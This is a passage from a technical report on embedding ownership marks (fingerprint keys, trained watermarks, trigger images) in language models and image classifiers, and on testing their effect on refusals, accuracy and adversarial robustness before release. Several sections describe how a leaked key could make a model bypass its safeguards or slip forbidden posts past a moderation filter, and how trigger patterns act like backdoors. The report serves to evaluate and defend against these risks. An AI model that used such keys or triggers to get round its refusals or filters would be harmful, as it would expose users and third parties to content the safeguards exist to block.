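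These numbers can't be used to predict how a fingerprint affects refusals. KGW and Gumbel change how every token is sampled, while a fingerprint changes the weights and leaves sampling alone. The operator can also turn off an output watermark, but a fingerprint's side effects stay in every copy of the model. The mark of Gloaguen and colleagues has features of both, because it trains a watermark into the weights. The separate test of the marked domain should therefore also cover refusals.

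Resampling is also less useful as a repair for a fingerprinted model. The owner of a published model can't make hosts generate several replies, and using a reward model to choose among them could hide the mark. Suppose a key produces its response 90 percent of the time and the reward model always scores an ordinary reply higher. The response then appears only if every candidate contains it, which happens 81 percent of the time with two candidates and 66 percent with four.

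Verma and colleagues found that the same change made one model more compliant and another more likely to refuse. Fingerprint owners therefore have good reason to test every marked model for both kinds of failure, because a clean result on one model is little evidence that another will pass.

### What the test should include

The owner should give the same inputs to the original, the marked model and any control model.

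| Inputs | What to count | Available sets |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, including jailbreak attempts | Replies that give real help | SORRY-Bench, HarmBench, StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench |
| Harmless look-alikes | Refusals | XSTest, OR-Bench, the harmless half of JailbreakBench |
| Questions that invite common falsehoods | False answers | TruthfulQA |
| Keys and near-misses, alone and combined with harmful requests | Fingerprint responses and changed refusals | The owner's own set |

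HarmBench covers 510 harmful behaviours, according to *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025). JailbreakBench is convenient because it pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on the same themes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, used 100 of each to show why a test needs both. Llama-3.1-8B refused 92 percent of the harmful requests and 10 percent of the harmless ones. When the same requests were disguised, it refused 99 percent of both. A test with only harmful requests would have recorded an improvement, even though the model no longer distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

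Zhang and colleagues call the difference between the two refusal rates the harm gap. In this example it fell from 82 points to zero. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 percent of the disguised harmful requests, a lower rate than Llama's, but it refused only 30 percent of the harmless ones, so its gap was 61 points.

The simplest scoring methods, which look for refusal phrases, can also mislead. In SafeTuneBed, one of the safety measures counts every reply without such a phrase as a successful attack. If a marked model answered a request for malware with its fingerprint response, such as "hedgehog", it would count as dangerous, although the actual fault is accidental activation. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) requires that a practical fingerprint not activate accidentally. The owner should therefore record fingerprint responses separately from both refusals and harmful replies.

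Language models make more flexible judges, but they need checking too. A judge that Zhang and colleagues tried, which sorts replies into jailbreaks and safe answers, flagged 61 to 70 percent of the replies to plain, harmless prompts. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing whether changes to a model weaken its safeguards, uses the StrongREJECT evaluator, which scores each reply from 0 to 1 for how far it complies and how specific and convincing it is. Its scores agree closely with human ratings. A graded score helps because some failures to refuse do more harm than others. One of Fraser and colleagues' models "fulfilled" a request for political insults with a mild complaint about the economy, while another produced a list of slurs.

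Small judging errors matter when two models are nearly the same. If a judge misclassifies 1 percent of replies at random, its verdicts on two models that behave identically will differ on about 10 of 500 requests. People should therefore read every reply where the verdict changed, without knowing which model wrote it, along with a sample of the rest.

A model's replies also vary by chance, so the owner should run each model several times at the temperature customers will use. Fraser and colleagues found that Llama was more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, although Mistral showed no clear difference. Zhang and colleagues found that repeating a test changed the harm gap by 1 to 6 points. An owner comparing marking methods should also apply each method several times with different seeds and test refusals each time.

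The keys themselves need a safety test because some methods train the model to ignore its system prompt when it receives a key. The owner should check whether a key, or something close to it, makes the model answer a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. If it does, anyone who discovers the key can use it to bypass the safeguards.

### Nine new failures among 500 requests

Suppose an owner puts 500 harmful requests to a model before and after marking it, with these invented results:

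| | Marked model refuses | Marked model complies |
|---|---|---|
| Original refuses | 451 | 9 |
| Original complies | 4 | 36 |

The original model complies with 40 harmful requests (8 percent), and the marked model complies with 45 (9 percent). The marked model complies with 9 requests that the original refused, and refuses 4 that the original complied with.

McNemar's exact test is the coin-toss calculation from the accuracy example, with one toss for each of the 13 requests on which the models differ. The probability of at least 9 heads is

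(715 + 286 + 78 + 13 + 1) / 8,192 = 0.133

The numbers in brackets are the ways to get 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13 heads, and 8,192 is the number of possible sequences. Doubling the result to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.27. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven in more than a quarter of such tests, so the result doesn't show that the mark caused the difference. The p-value would have fallen below 0.05 only if the 13 changes had split at least as unevenly as 11 to 2.

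The result doesn't show that the mark is harmless either. The 95 percent paired interval for the change in harmful replies runs from a fall of 0.4 percentage points to a rise of 2.4. At the upper end, harmful replies would rise from 8 to 10.4 percent of such requests, an increase of almost a third. The test is too small to rule this out, and the number of requests an owner needs to test depends on the largest rise they are willing to accept.

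Running the original model a second time would help to interpret the 13 changes. If its two runs differ on 12 requests, ordinary variation between runs could account for nearly all of the changes. If they differ on only one or two, the mark or its training probably changed some of the replies, though it would still be uncertain whether the model became more or less safe.

The owner can use the control model to find which part of the training caused the change. If the control newly fails on 8 requests and newly refuses 4, for example, most of the change would seem to come from the ordinary samples. The owner could then try replacing the answers in those samples with the original model's answers.

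The harmless look-alikes can show a pattern that is unclear from the harmful requests. Suppose the original model refuses 50 of 500 look-alikes, and the marked model answers 20 of those 50 but refuses 6 that the original answered. The exact test gives a p-value of about 0.009, which is good evidence that the mark has made the model more permissive. Together with the 9 new failures, this would suggest guard attenuation. The harm gap alone would not show the problem, because it rises from 82.0 to 83.8 points. The owner should therefore report both refusal rates as well as the gap.

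The importance of the nine new failures also depends on what they contain. If they are all mild insults, the owner may decide to run a larger test before doing anything else. If one contains usable instructions for a serious crime, the owner should, whatever the p-value, check whether the marked model gives such instructions repeatedly and whether the original ever does.

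## Testing marked image classifiers against adversarial inputs

The effect of an ownership mark on adversarial robustness is easiest to measure in an image classifier, a model that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. The experiments here date from 2018 to 2024 and mostly used small models, and their results seem to conflict. In 2019 one team reported that marking raised a classifier's accuracy on adversarial images by up to 18 percentage points, but in 2022 another team found a loss of up to 18 points.

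### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input altered to mislead a model. For images, a perturbation budget limits how far each pixel may change. With a budget of 10/255, a colour value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 can move by at most 10, a change people barely notice.

The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes an image in small steps. At each step, the attacker uses the model's weights to calculate whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the loss on the correct class. The attacker moves every pixel a little in that direction and trims any total change that exceeds the budget. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a pixel needs at least 25 steps of 0.01 to reach a budget of 0.25.

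Adversarial training attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered images. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share of altered ones. An attack can miss alterations that would have caused errors, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit, and a better attack with the same budget could lower it.

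### Trigger images with the wrong labels

To mark a classifier, the owner adds trigger images with chosen labels to the training data. These triggers do the same job as the keys of a language model. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018) used randomly chosen images with random labels, so that knowing some of the triggers doesn't help anyone work out the others. An unmarked classifier with ten classes matches a random label one time in ten.

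In *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, Szyller and Asokan (2022) tested such marks on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). Each mark consisted of 100 images from an unrelated dataset: clothing for the digit classifier, digits for the clothing classifier and traffic signs for the CIFAR-10 classifier.

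They trained classifiers adversarially with and without the triggers, for the same number of passes over the data, so the unmarked classifiers serve as controls. They attacked both with PGD, using a perturbation budget of 0.25 for the first two datasets and 10/255 for CIFAR-10. The table gives averages, in percent, over five unmarked and ten marked models per dataset.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, unmarked | Clean accuracy, marked | Robust accuracy, unmarked | Robust accuracy, marked | Triggers recognised |
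|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 | 97 | 95 | 88 | 99 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87 | 80 | 69 | 51 | 99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 88 or 82 | 78 | 82 | 65 | 97 |

The marks remained readable, but robust accuracy fell by 7, 18 and 17 points. Robust accuracy also varied between markings, with a standard deviation of 11 points on Fashion-MNIST, so an owner who marks one model could lose far more or far less than the average.

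The loss of clean accuracy is less certain. The paper gives the unmarked CIFAR-10 figure as 88 percent in one table and 82 in another, so the loss is either 10 points or 4. Szyller and Asokan used an equivalence test like Kaplan's to check whether the loss stayed below a preset limit of 10 points. The test did not establish this for Fashion-MNIST (p = 0.15) or CIFAR-10 (p = 0.07). Both datasets passed at a limit of 11 points, and the paper concludes that clean accuracy was not in conflict. But the researchers tried that limit only after the test at 10 points had failed, and few owners would accept even a 10-point loss.

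The drop in robust accuracy surprised the researchers, because they had chosen triggers that look nothing like the training images. They suspect that the model nevertheless represents the triggers as close to the training images. If so, the triggers' random labels would create small regions of wrong answers near ordinary images, and an attack could reach those regions by changing an image slightly. The paper doesn't test this explanation directly.

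### Attempts to recover the lost robustness

Szyller and Asokan tried several remedies, including training on the triggers separately without altering them adversarially. This raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 65 to 69 percent but left it at 51 percent on Fashion-MNIST. Adversarial training with a smaller budget brought the loss of accuracy on Fashion-MNIST within the limit, but a model trained this way has little protection against attacks with a larger budget.

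Using 25 triggers instead of 100 also improved robust accuracy, though Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 still failed the test. For CIFAR-10, the smaller set raised the chance of a false match from about 1 in 10⁹² to 1 in 10¹⁸, still far lower than any ownership dispute requires. By the same formula, requiring seven matches out of ten triggers keeps the false-positive rate just below 1 in 100,000. The owner of a ten-class classifier therefore has little reason to embed a hundred triggers, except as a reserve against removal or repeated disputes.

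Two other ways of proving ownership left robust accuracy almost unchanged, but each had a problem. Radioactive data marks a model through faint changes to a tenth of its training images, and adversarial training practically erased this mark. Dataset inference is an intrinsic fingerprint that compares how a model responds to its owner's training data and to other data. It survived adversarial training, but when the researchers trained one model on each half of CIFAR-10, the test wrongly identified the second model as a copy of the first, with a p-value of 10⁻¹².

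### Why BlackMarks reported a gain

In *BlackMarks*, Chen, Darvish Rouhani and Koushanfar (2019) started with ordinarily trained classifiers. They made triggers by altering images until the classifier mistook them for a different class, with a large perturbation budget of 0.5. They then trained the model for 15 more passes on ordinary data and these triggers, labelling each trigger with its original class. The mark stores a string of bits. The owner divides the classes into two groups that stand for 0 and 1, then reads the string from the model's answers.

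With 50 triggers, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 went from 92.09 to 92.19 percent. Accuracy on adversarial images, in percent, rose under all four attacks:

| Attack | MNIST, unmarked | MNIST, marked | CIFAR-10, unmarked | CIFAR-10, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, a single large step | 58.7 | 75.0 | 36.5 | 36.9 |
| JSMA, which changes a few pixels | 5.0 | 10.2 | 76.6 | 77.2 |
| MIM, repeated steps with momentum | 59.2 | 77.5 | 54.0 | 56.8 |
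| CW, which searches for a small change | 87.5 | 89.9 | 43.0 | 44.8 |

The type of trigger probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Chen and colleagues taught the model correct answers to adversarial images, which they note works much like adversarial training. The largest gain was against MIM, the attack they had used to make the triggers. Training on the triggers with random labels instead taught the model wrong answers.

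The starting models also differed. A classifier with ordinary training has little robustness to lose, so training it on a few hundred adversarial images can make it more robust. An adversarially trained classifier has already learned from altered versions of its whole training set, and embedding a mark can disturb what it learned.

The strength of the attacks is harder to compare because Chen and colleagues do not state the budgets they used in testing. Accuracy can depend heavily on the budget. In *Elevating Defenses* (Thakkar, Zizzo and Maffeis, 2023), an adversarially trained MNIST classifier got 92.8 percent of the images right at a budget of 0.25, 46.3 percent at 0.3 and 0.1 percent at 0.4. The unmarked MNIST classifier in the BlackMarks experiment got 87.5 percent right under CW even without adversarial training, so that attack was probably mild.

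The gain is weaker evidence than the loss because the experiment had no control model trained for 15 extra passes without triggers. The paper also does not report repeating the marking, so the CIFAR-10 gains of 0.4 to 2.9 points might not recur in another run. The result suggests that triggers with correct labels need not harm an ordinary classifier, but it does not suggest that a mark can replace adversarial training.

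### Making triggers with adversarial training

Thakkar and colleagues tried to combine a mark with adversarial training by using triggers that resemble the altered images in the training data. They generated 100 triggers with an adversarially trained model and gave them a larger perturbation budget than the training images to keep the two distinguishable. The budgets were 0.4 for triggers and 0.25 for training images on MNIST, and 0.3 and 0.15 on Fashion-MNIST.

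They also repeated the experiment with unrelated images as triggers and again found a loss. On MNIST, robust accuracy fell from 92.8 to 88.4 percent with unrelated triggers but only to 92.0 percent with adversarial ones. On Fashion-MNIST, it fell from 71.0 to 57.8 percent with unrelated triggers and to 65.8 percent with adversarial ones. The adversarial triggers avoided about four-fifths of the loss on MNIST and three-fifths on Fashion-MNIST. Clean accuracy stayed within half a point of the unmarked model's on both datasets.

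A loss of 5 points on Fashion-MNIST doesn't support the paper's claim that the marked model is as robust as an unmarked one. The evidence also covers only two simple datasets and includes no error bars. The test attack took only as many steps as a pixel needs to reach the maximum allowed change, so a longer attack might find more errors.

An unmarked model with adversarial training might also recognise such triggers and look like a copy. The larger budget is meant to prevent this, and the unmarked classifiers correctly labelled fewer than 1 percent of images altered that strongly. But a rival's model trained for robustness at the larger budget might still be mistaken for a copy. Thakkar and colleagues reply that models trained at such budgets lose too much accuracy to be useful.

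When a thief trained new models on the original's answers, those models recognised 54 to 68 percent of the adversarial triggers, compared with 5 to 9 percent of the unrelated images. In an exact copy of the Fashion-MNIST classifier, however, the unrelated triggers were harder to remove by fine-tuning or deleting weights. The triggers that better preserve robust accuracy can therefore be less persistent.

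### Adversarial training can weaken the mark

In *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether adversarial training makes a mark harder to remove. Their trigger was the word "TEST" printed on a CIFAR-10 image, which the model learned to classify as an airplane. They trained marked models normally and with two forms of adversarial training, then tried to remove the mark using six methods.

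An average of 40 percent of the triggers still worked in the ordinarily trained model, compared with 29 percent in the model adversarially trained with PGD and 31 percent in the one trained with a variant called TRADES. Simple fine-tuning left 57 percent of the triggers working in the ordinary model and 21 percent in the PGD-trained one, but under two of the six removal methods, more triggers still worked in the PGD-trained model.

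Adversarial training keeps a model's answers stable when the image changes, but removing a mark changes the model's weights. Gan and colleagues therefore see no reason to expect the training to protect the mark, though they leave explaining the decline to future work.

Their own method searches for the small change to the weights that would damage the mark most, then trains the model to keep the mark despite that change. On average, 90 percent of the triggers survived attempts to remove the mark. Compared with an ordinary mark, clean accuracy was 0.4 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 points lower on a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. These experiments did not measure accuracy on adversarial images, so an owner who uses the method has to test that separately.

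### Using a trigger to force an error

Someone who learns a trigger may be able to use it to make the model fail. If the triggers are 100 particular pictures of traffic signs, an attacker who knows them can cause errors on those pictures. A pattern such as "TEST" is more dangerous because it works on almost any image. An attacker can print it on a photograph of a truck, and the classifier will label the truck an airplane.

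The attacker may not need a leak to find the pattern. One removal method that Gan and colleagues tested starts by reconstructing the pattern from the model, and it left only 21 percent of the ordinary "TEST" mark working. It was less effective against marks that use unrelated images, which share no pattern to reconstruct. An owner who reveals a pattern to prove ownership also exposes every customer whose copy still carries it.

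*Reliable Model Watermarking* (2024) argues that all marks of this poisoning type create shortcuts that attackers can exploit. It proposes a marking method intended to resist removal without making evasion easier.

*Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking* (2022) studies marks that a dataset's owner hides in the images so that models trained on them carry the mark. It defines such a mark as harmless if clean accuracy falls by less than a chosen amount. A classifier could meet this definition and still misclassify every image that contains the trigger, because clean accuracy is measured only on images without it.

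Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Watermark*, therefore define a harmful degree, the share of verification images that the marked model gets wrong:

H = (number of trigger images with a wrong answer) / (number of trigger images)

The harmful degree is the share of the owner's test images that the marked model misclassifies, judged by each image's true class rather than the label the owner assigned. The relatively harmful degree subtracts the error rate of an unmarked model on the same images. Suppose the owner prints a pattern on 200 photographs, and the marked model misclassifies 196 of them and the unmarked model 10. The harmful degree is 0.98 and the relatively harmful degree is 0.93. The relatively harmful degree is more informative because the pattern may hide part of the picture and cause some errors even in an unmarked model.

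Guo and colleagues argue that a mark based on wrong answers can never be harmless. Even if the wrong answers are random, an attacker can still cause an error, though not choose which one. Their alternative trains the model to correctly classify difficult images that an unmarked model gets wrong. BlackMarks has the same advantage, since its final triggers are images that the marked model gets right and the unmarked models get wrong. Its harmful degree on these triggers is 0, and its relatively harmful degree is −1.

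The harmful degree covers only the images the owner tests, so a low value doesn't rule out a loss of robust accuracy on other images. It also counts a trivial mistake the same as a dangerous one and doesn't measure how easily someone could discover the trigger.

### What to test before releasing a marked classifier

The owner should compare the marked classifier with an unmarked one that had the same adversarial training, and attack each model separately. Images altered to fool the unmarked model may not fool the marked one, which would make the marked model look more robust than it is. The tests should cover several limits on how much each pixel can change. Each attack should be run from several random starting points and take more steps than a pixel needs to reach the limit. If robust accuracy rises after marking, the owner should confirm the gain with a stronger attack before relying on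 it.

The owner should also measure the harmful degree, which for a pattern trigger means adding the pattern to many ordinary images from every class. Whoever approves the model also needs to know about suppliers' marks. Szyller and Asokan describe a developer who wants a robust model but buys marked data and uses a training service that embeds its own mark. They recommend that such suppliers disclose in advance which training methods their marks conflict with.

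### Why the figures don't apply to language models

A 17-point drop in a CIFAR-10 classifier's robust accuracy doesn't predict how a marked language model will behave. Robust accuracy is measured against small pixel changes within a set limit, whereas text changes by whole characters or tokens, and changing even one word can alter the correct answer. Jailbreak tests are the nearest equivalent for a chat model, but they measure refusals rather than correct classifications. The classifiers with the largest losses were also adversarially trained on every image, which is very different from how chat models are usually trained.

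Forced errors also differ between classifiers and language models. A classifier has to choose one of its normal classes, so a forced answer such as "airplane" looks like any other. A language model's fingerprint response often stands out, but usually only the person who sends the key sees it.

When a language model screens content written by others, the risk is closer to a classifier's. Someone who learned a key could add it to a forbidden post, and the model might return its fingerprint response instead of a verdict. If the surrounding software treats an unexpected answer as approval, the post gets through. The owner can check for this by adding keys to posts that the filter should block and counting how many it lets through.

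## Setting the acceptable loss and deciding on release

Testing gives the owner a range of plausible losses for each kind of behaviour. The owner has to compare that range with a limit to decide on release, but there appears to be no generally accepted limit for marked models.

### Standards that measure the loss but don't limit it

In June, the engineers' association IEEE (2026) issued a standard for evaluating ways to trace neural networks. It covers the computing required, detection after someone has modified the model, and the effect of a mark on performance. IEEE's summary gives no maximum for that effect. According to IEEE, a 2023 standard also provides methods for measuring whether marking makes a model worse.

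Both standards adopt the work of MPAI, a group that writes specifications for AI-based coding of media and data. In a related specification, MPAI (2026) defines "imperceptibility" as the difference between a network's performance before and after marking, and notes that each application may need a different balance between imperceptibility, robustness and cost. The models it prescribes for testing all process images, so the owner of a language model can use the approach but needs different tests.

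Papers on marking tend to be vague about how much loss is acceptable. *SEAL* (2025), a method for language models, requires that the mark not degrade the model's usefulness on later tasks. *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking* (2025) describes a small drop on CIFAR-10 as "within acceptable limits" but doesn't state the limits. *ChainMarks* (2025) comes closest to giving a number, calling the effect of its mark "negligible, typically under 1%". Accuracy fell from 92.3 to 91.5 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 69.1 to 68.3 percent on CIFAR-100, a harder version with 100 classes. But the error rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 7.7 to 8.5 percent, so a customer would see about a tenth more errors.

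The European Union's AI Act doesn't set a number either. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The instructions for use must state the accuracy level and how the provider measured it. Providers must also guard against adversarial examples and poisoned training data where relevant. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval.

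These duties fall on the provider of the high-risk system. A company that only sells a general-purpose language model is not directly subject to Article 15, but a customer who builds a recruitment tool on that model is. The customer needs accuracy figures for the marked version, because the tool will use that version. Whoever approves the model should also tell the customer that it contains hidden triggers.

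### Limits in drug trials and speed benchmarks

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a new drug is cheaper or has fewer side effects than an established one. They only need to show that the new drug isn't unacceptably less effective. No trial can rule out every tiny difference, so before the trial starts they set a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss of effectiveness they will accept.

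The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance on such trials describes two steps for setting the margin. Suppose earlier trials show that the established drug prevents at least 4 deaths per 100 patients compared with a placebo. If the new drug allowed 4 more deaths per 100 than the established one, it might be no better than the placebo, so the margin cannot exceed 4. The researchers then decide how much of the benefit patients must keep. If they must keep half, the margin is 2 deaths per 100. The new drug passes if the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for additional deaths per 100 patients is below 2.

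A model's owner can set a limit on accuracy loss in the same way. If the new model is 3 points more accurate than its predecessor on a customer's tasks, a mark that lowers accuracy by 3 points cancels the improvement. Keeping half the improvement would allow a loss of 1.5 points. The limit should usually be lower than that, because an ownership mark mainly benefits the owner, whereas a patient who takes a slightly weaker drug normally gets something in return.

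Drug researchers also worry about "biocreep". If each new drug is slightly worse than the last and becomes the comparison for the next, a series of successful trials can end with a drug that barely works. A model could degrade in the same way if its owner marks it, compresses it and marks it again for a new customer, even if each step stays within a 1-point margin. The owner can prevent this by comparing each new version with the unmarked original and setting one margin for the total loss.

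MLPerf Inference, an industry benchmark of how fast computers run AI models, uses a simpler limit. Companies may compress a model to make it faster, but the compressed model must usually keep at least 99 percent of the reference model's accuracy. Some tasks also have a stricter category that requires 99.9 percent. If the reference model scores 70.0 percent, the two minimums are 69.3 and 69.93 percent. The marked model in the earlier accuracy example scored 69.6 percent, so it would meet the first minimum but not the second.

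A relative floor allows a larger drop when the original score is higher. In *ChainMarks*, the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models both lost 0.8 points, but only the CIFAR-10 model would meet the 99 percent floor.

A relative floor, which requires the marked model to keep a set share of its original score, can be dangerous for refusals. If a model refuses 99.9 percent of harmful requests, a floor at 99 percent of that rate would allow refusals to fall to 98.9 percent, so harmful replies could rise from 1 to 11 per 1,000 harmful requests. The owner should therefore set the safety margin as a limit on the number of additional harmful replies.

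### Four rules for the same marked model

The accuracy and safety examples can describe the same marked model. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 points on 10,000 questions (90 percent interval: 0.01 to 0.79), and its rate of harmful replies rose by 1.0 point on 500 dangerous requests (95 percent interval: −0.4 to 2.4). Whether the model passes depends heavily on the release rule.

A rule of **no detectable loss** is the natural reading of *SEAL*'s requirement. Nobody has to declare some amount of harm acceptable, and with a large test it is the strictest of the four rules. But owners can pass more easily by testing too little. The marked model passes on both accuracy and safety because neither change was significant in a two-sided test. With a million questions, the same rule could reject a model over a loss of 0.05 points that no customer would notice.

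Each task has a fixed margin, and the model passes only if the worst plausible loss, the upper end of the interval, is below it. This gives the owner a reason to test more, because a larger test narrows the interval and helps a good model pass. The accuracy result passes with a margin of 1 point but fails with a margin of 0.5, and the safety result fails with either.

This rule has a weakness because someone has to choose the margin, and a round number can look more scientific than it is. Szyller and Asokan allowed classifiers to lose 10 points of accuracy and tried 11 when some failed. Before choosing a margin, the owner can work out its practical consequences. For a service that answers a million questions a month, a margin of 1 point allows up to 10,000 more wrong answers each month. The margin is too wide if the owner would be embarrassed to tell customers that.

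An owner can limit the acceptable loss to the ordinary variation between training runs. Developers who train the same model with different random seeds get slightly different versions, and they would normally be willing to release any of them. If a mark changes the model no more than a new seed would, it arguably leaves customers no worse off than chance would. This limit comes from measurements, so the owner can't adjust it to suit the result.

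However, the rule allows the largest losses when training is least reliable. Suppose several control models differ by up to 0.6 points in accuracy and 3 points in harmful replies. If the upper end of the interval must stay within that range, the marked model fails on accuracy, where it lost little, and passes on safety, where harmful replies may have risen by almost a third. In the experiments by Fraser and colleagues, the harmfulness of one fine-tuned model varied by 9 points between seeds, and a limit that wide would allow almost any loss of safety. Changing the seed also improves a model about as often as it worsens it, whereas a damaging mark lowers the average performance of every future version. Few developers can afford to train a large model from scratch several times just to measure the variation.

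**Expected harm against the value of proof.** This rule is the only one that takes account of why the owner wants a mark. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 5 percent chance of a dispute over a stolen copy, that the mark would raise the chance of winning it by 60 percentage points, and that winning is worth $10 million. The expected value of the mark is

0.05 × 0.60 × $10,000,000 = $300,000

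If the model answers 100 million questions over the same period, a loss of 0.4 points means 400,000 more wrong answers. At 50 cents each, they cost $200,000, so the mark is worth embedding. If the loss is 0.79 points, the upper end of the interval, the wrong answers cost $395,000 and the mark is not worth embedding.

By the same calculation, a weak enough mark isn't worth any noticeable loss. Determined hosts have evaded most of the fingerprints tested against them, which lowers the loss worth accepting. If a mark raised the chance of winning by only 30 percentage points, it would be worth $150,000, less than the wrong answers cost.

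The drawback is that the owner, who wants the mark, has to guess most of these numbers. The cost of lost safety is even harder to estimate. If the model receives 100,000 dangerous requests, a 1-point rise in the rate of harmful replies means 1,000 more of them. With the original figures, $100,000 of value remains after the cost of wrong answers, so the mark breaks even if each additional harmful reply costs $100 on average. One reply that helps someone commit a serious crime could cost more than all the others together, and nobody has a good estimate of how often that happens.

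| Rule | Accuracy: loss of 0.4 points | Harmful replies: rise of 1.0 point |
|---|---|---|
| No detectable loss (two-sided test) | Passes | Passes |
| Margin of 1 point | Passes | Fails |
| Margin of 0.5 points | Fails | Fails |
| Variation between runs (0.6 and 3 points) | Fails | Passes |
| Expected harm against value of proof | Passes at 0.4 points, fails at 0.79 | Depends on the cost of a harmful reply |

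A fixed margin is the best basis for a release decision because it is the only one of these rules that both sets the tolerable loss in advance and puts the burden of proof on the owner. The cost calculation still helps in choosing the accuracy margin. With the original figures, the mark breaks even at an accuracy loss of 0.6 points, so a margin of 1 point would be too large.

### Whether to trade accuracy but not safety

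The strongest reason to treat accuracy loss and safety loss differently is that they can fall on different people. Customers who get less accurate answers can ask for a lower price or leave, so it is reasonable to let them bargain with the owner over accuracy. But a less safe model might harm strangers, and neither the customers nor the owner can consent on their behalf.

There is no clear line between accuracy and safety. A wrong drug dose counts as an accuracy error on a medical test, even though it could injure a patient. Refusing too many harmless requests counts as a safety fault but mostly annoys customers. A rule based on the names of the benchmarks would misjudge the harm in both cases.

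Another possible objection is that ownership marks benefit the public. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* argues that platforms and regulators often can't trace a harmful output to a particular model family, and that reliable fingerprints would help them hold someone accountable. If a mark helped to trace a dangerous leaked model, refusing even a tiny loss of safety could leave the public worse off. This argument is plausible for a mark that investigators can use, but much weaker for a secret mark that only the owner can check and that serves a licensing dispute.

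A complete ban on trading safety for an ownership mark is impossible, because no test can show that harmful replies haven't increased at all. The owner can instead set a small margin for safety loss without considering the mark's value, so that a more valuable mark doesn't justify a larger loss. The same margin should apply to accuracy errors that can injure people. Even if the test results fall within the margin, the owner shouldn't release a marked model that repeatedly answers the most serious requests with dangerous instructions that the original refuses to give.

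### How many questions a margin requires

The number of test questions depends on the margin, on how often the two models disagree and on the true size of the loss. For a paired test, a good approximation is

n = (a + b)² · (f − d²) / (M − d)²

M is the margin, d is the true loss and f is the share of questions on which one model succeeds and the other fails, all as fractions. The value of a is 1.645 for a 90 percent interval and 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The value of b is 0 for an even chance of passing and 0.84 for an 80 percent chance.

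In the safety example, the models disagreed on 2.6 percent of the requests. With 500 requests, the 95 percent interval reached 1.4 points to either side. Bringing this half-width down to 0.5 points takes about 4,000 paired requests:

1.96² × (0.026 − 0.01²) / 0.005² ≈ 3,980

A test of 4,000 requests isn't enough to make a harmless model likely to pass. Even if harmful replies hadn't really increased, the measured change would be above zero about half the time, and any rise above zero would push the upper end of the interval past the 0.5-point limit. The owner needs about 8,200 requests for an 80 percent chance of passing. If the 1.0-point rise is real, the larger test will usually confirm it. Even with 4,000 requests and the same rates, the interval would run from 0.5 to 1.5 points.

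The table gives the approximate number of questions for a mark that does no damage, assuming the models disagree as often as they did in the examples.

| Test | Margin | Even chance of passing | 80 percent chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 90 percent interval | 1 point | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| Accuracy, 90 percent interval | 0.5 points | 6,100 | 13,900 |
| Harmful replies, 95 percent interval | 1 point | 1,000 | 2,000 |
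| Harmful replies, 95 percent interval | 0.5 points | 4,000 | 8,200 |

The test needs far more questions when the true loss is close to the margin. If the mark truly lowers accuracy by 0.4 points, the model needs a test of about 350,000 questions to have an 80 percent chance of passing with a 0.5-point margin. Reducing the loss would take fewer resources than running a test that large.

Collecting thousands of dangerous requests is difficult too. Even after combining five datasets, Verma and colleagues had fewer than 4,000. An owner can produce more by rewording the same requests, but these aren't independent, since a model that fails on one version is likely to fail on the others. Ten versions each of 400 requests therefore provide less information than 4,000 different requests. If an owner can't collect enough, calling the small test a pass would hide the shortage, so the owner has to accept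 a wider margin openly or do without the mark.

### When the marked model fails

A model can fail because the loss is too large or because the test is too small to show whether the loss is acceptable. If the whole interval lies above the margin, the mark has done too much damage and more testing won't help. If the interval includes the margin, the result is inconclusive. Both failures in the examples are inconclusive, so the owner could reasonably start with a larger test.

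The owner should fix the size of that test in advance, because adding questions until the model passes makes a harmful mark more likely to pass by chance. Marking the model repeatedly and testing each version creates the same problem. If the true loss is exactly at the margin, each marked version has about a 5 percent chance of passing a test based on the 90 percent interval. Over five independent attempts, the chance of at least one pass rises to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. The final version therefore needs to be tested on fresh questions.

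If embedding the mark has really damaged the model, the owner can first try keeping the model closer to the original during training, though this makes the mark somewhat less persistent. Another first step, if harmful replies have increased, is to add refusals to the ordinary training samples.

Using fewer keys also reduces the damage, but the owner must then recalculate how many matches prove ownership and how many altered copies that threshold would miss. If the mark can no longer support an ownership claim, embedding it doesn't justify even a small loss of accuracy or safety.

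Gloaguen and colleagues train a watermark of adjustable strength into a model's answers on one subject. A weaker setting does less harm to the text but takes more queries to detect. They tested several strengths on Qwen2.5-3B with French prompts, and 1,000 queries were enough to detect the mark at every one. An owner who can send that many queries without the host noticing could choose a weak setting and accept a longer test.

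Changing the method makes sense when the damage persists at the lowest useful strength. The owner then has to repeat the tests of accuracy, refusals and adversarial robustness, because the previous results do not apply to the new method.

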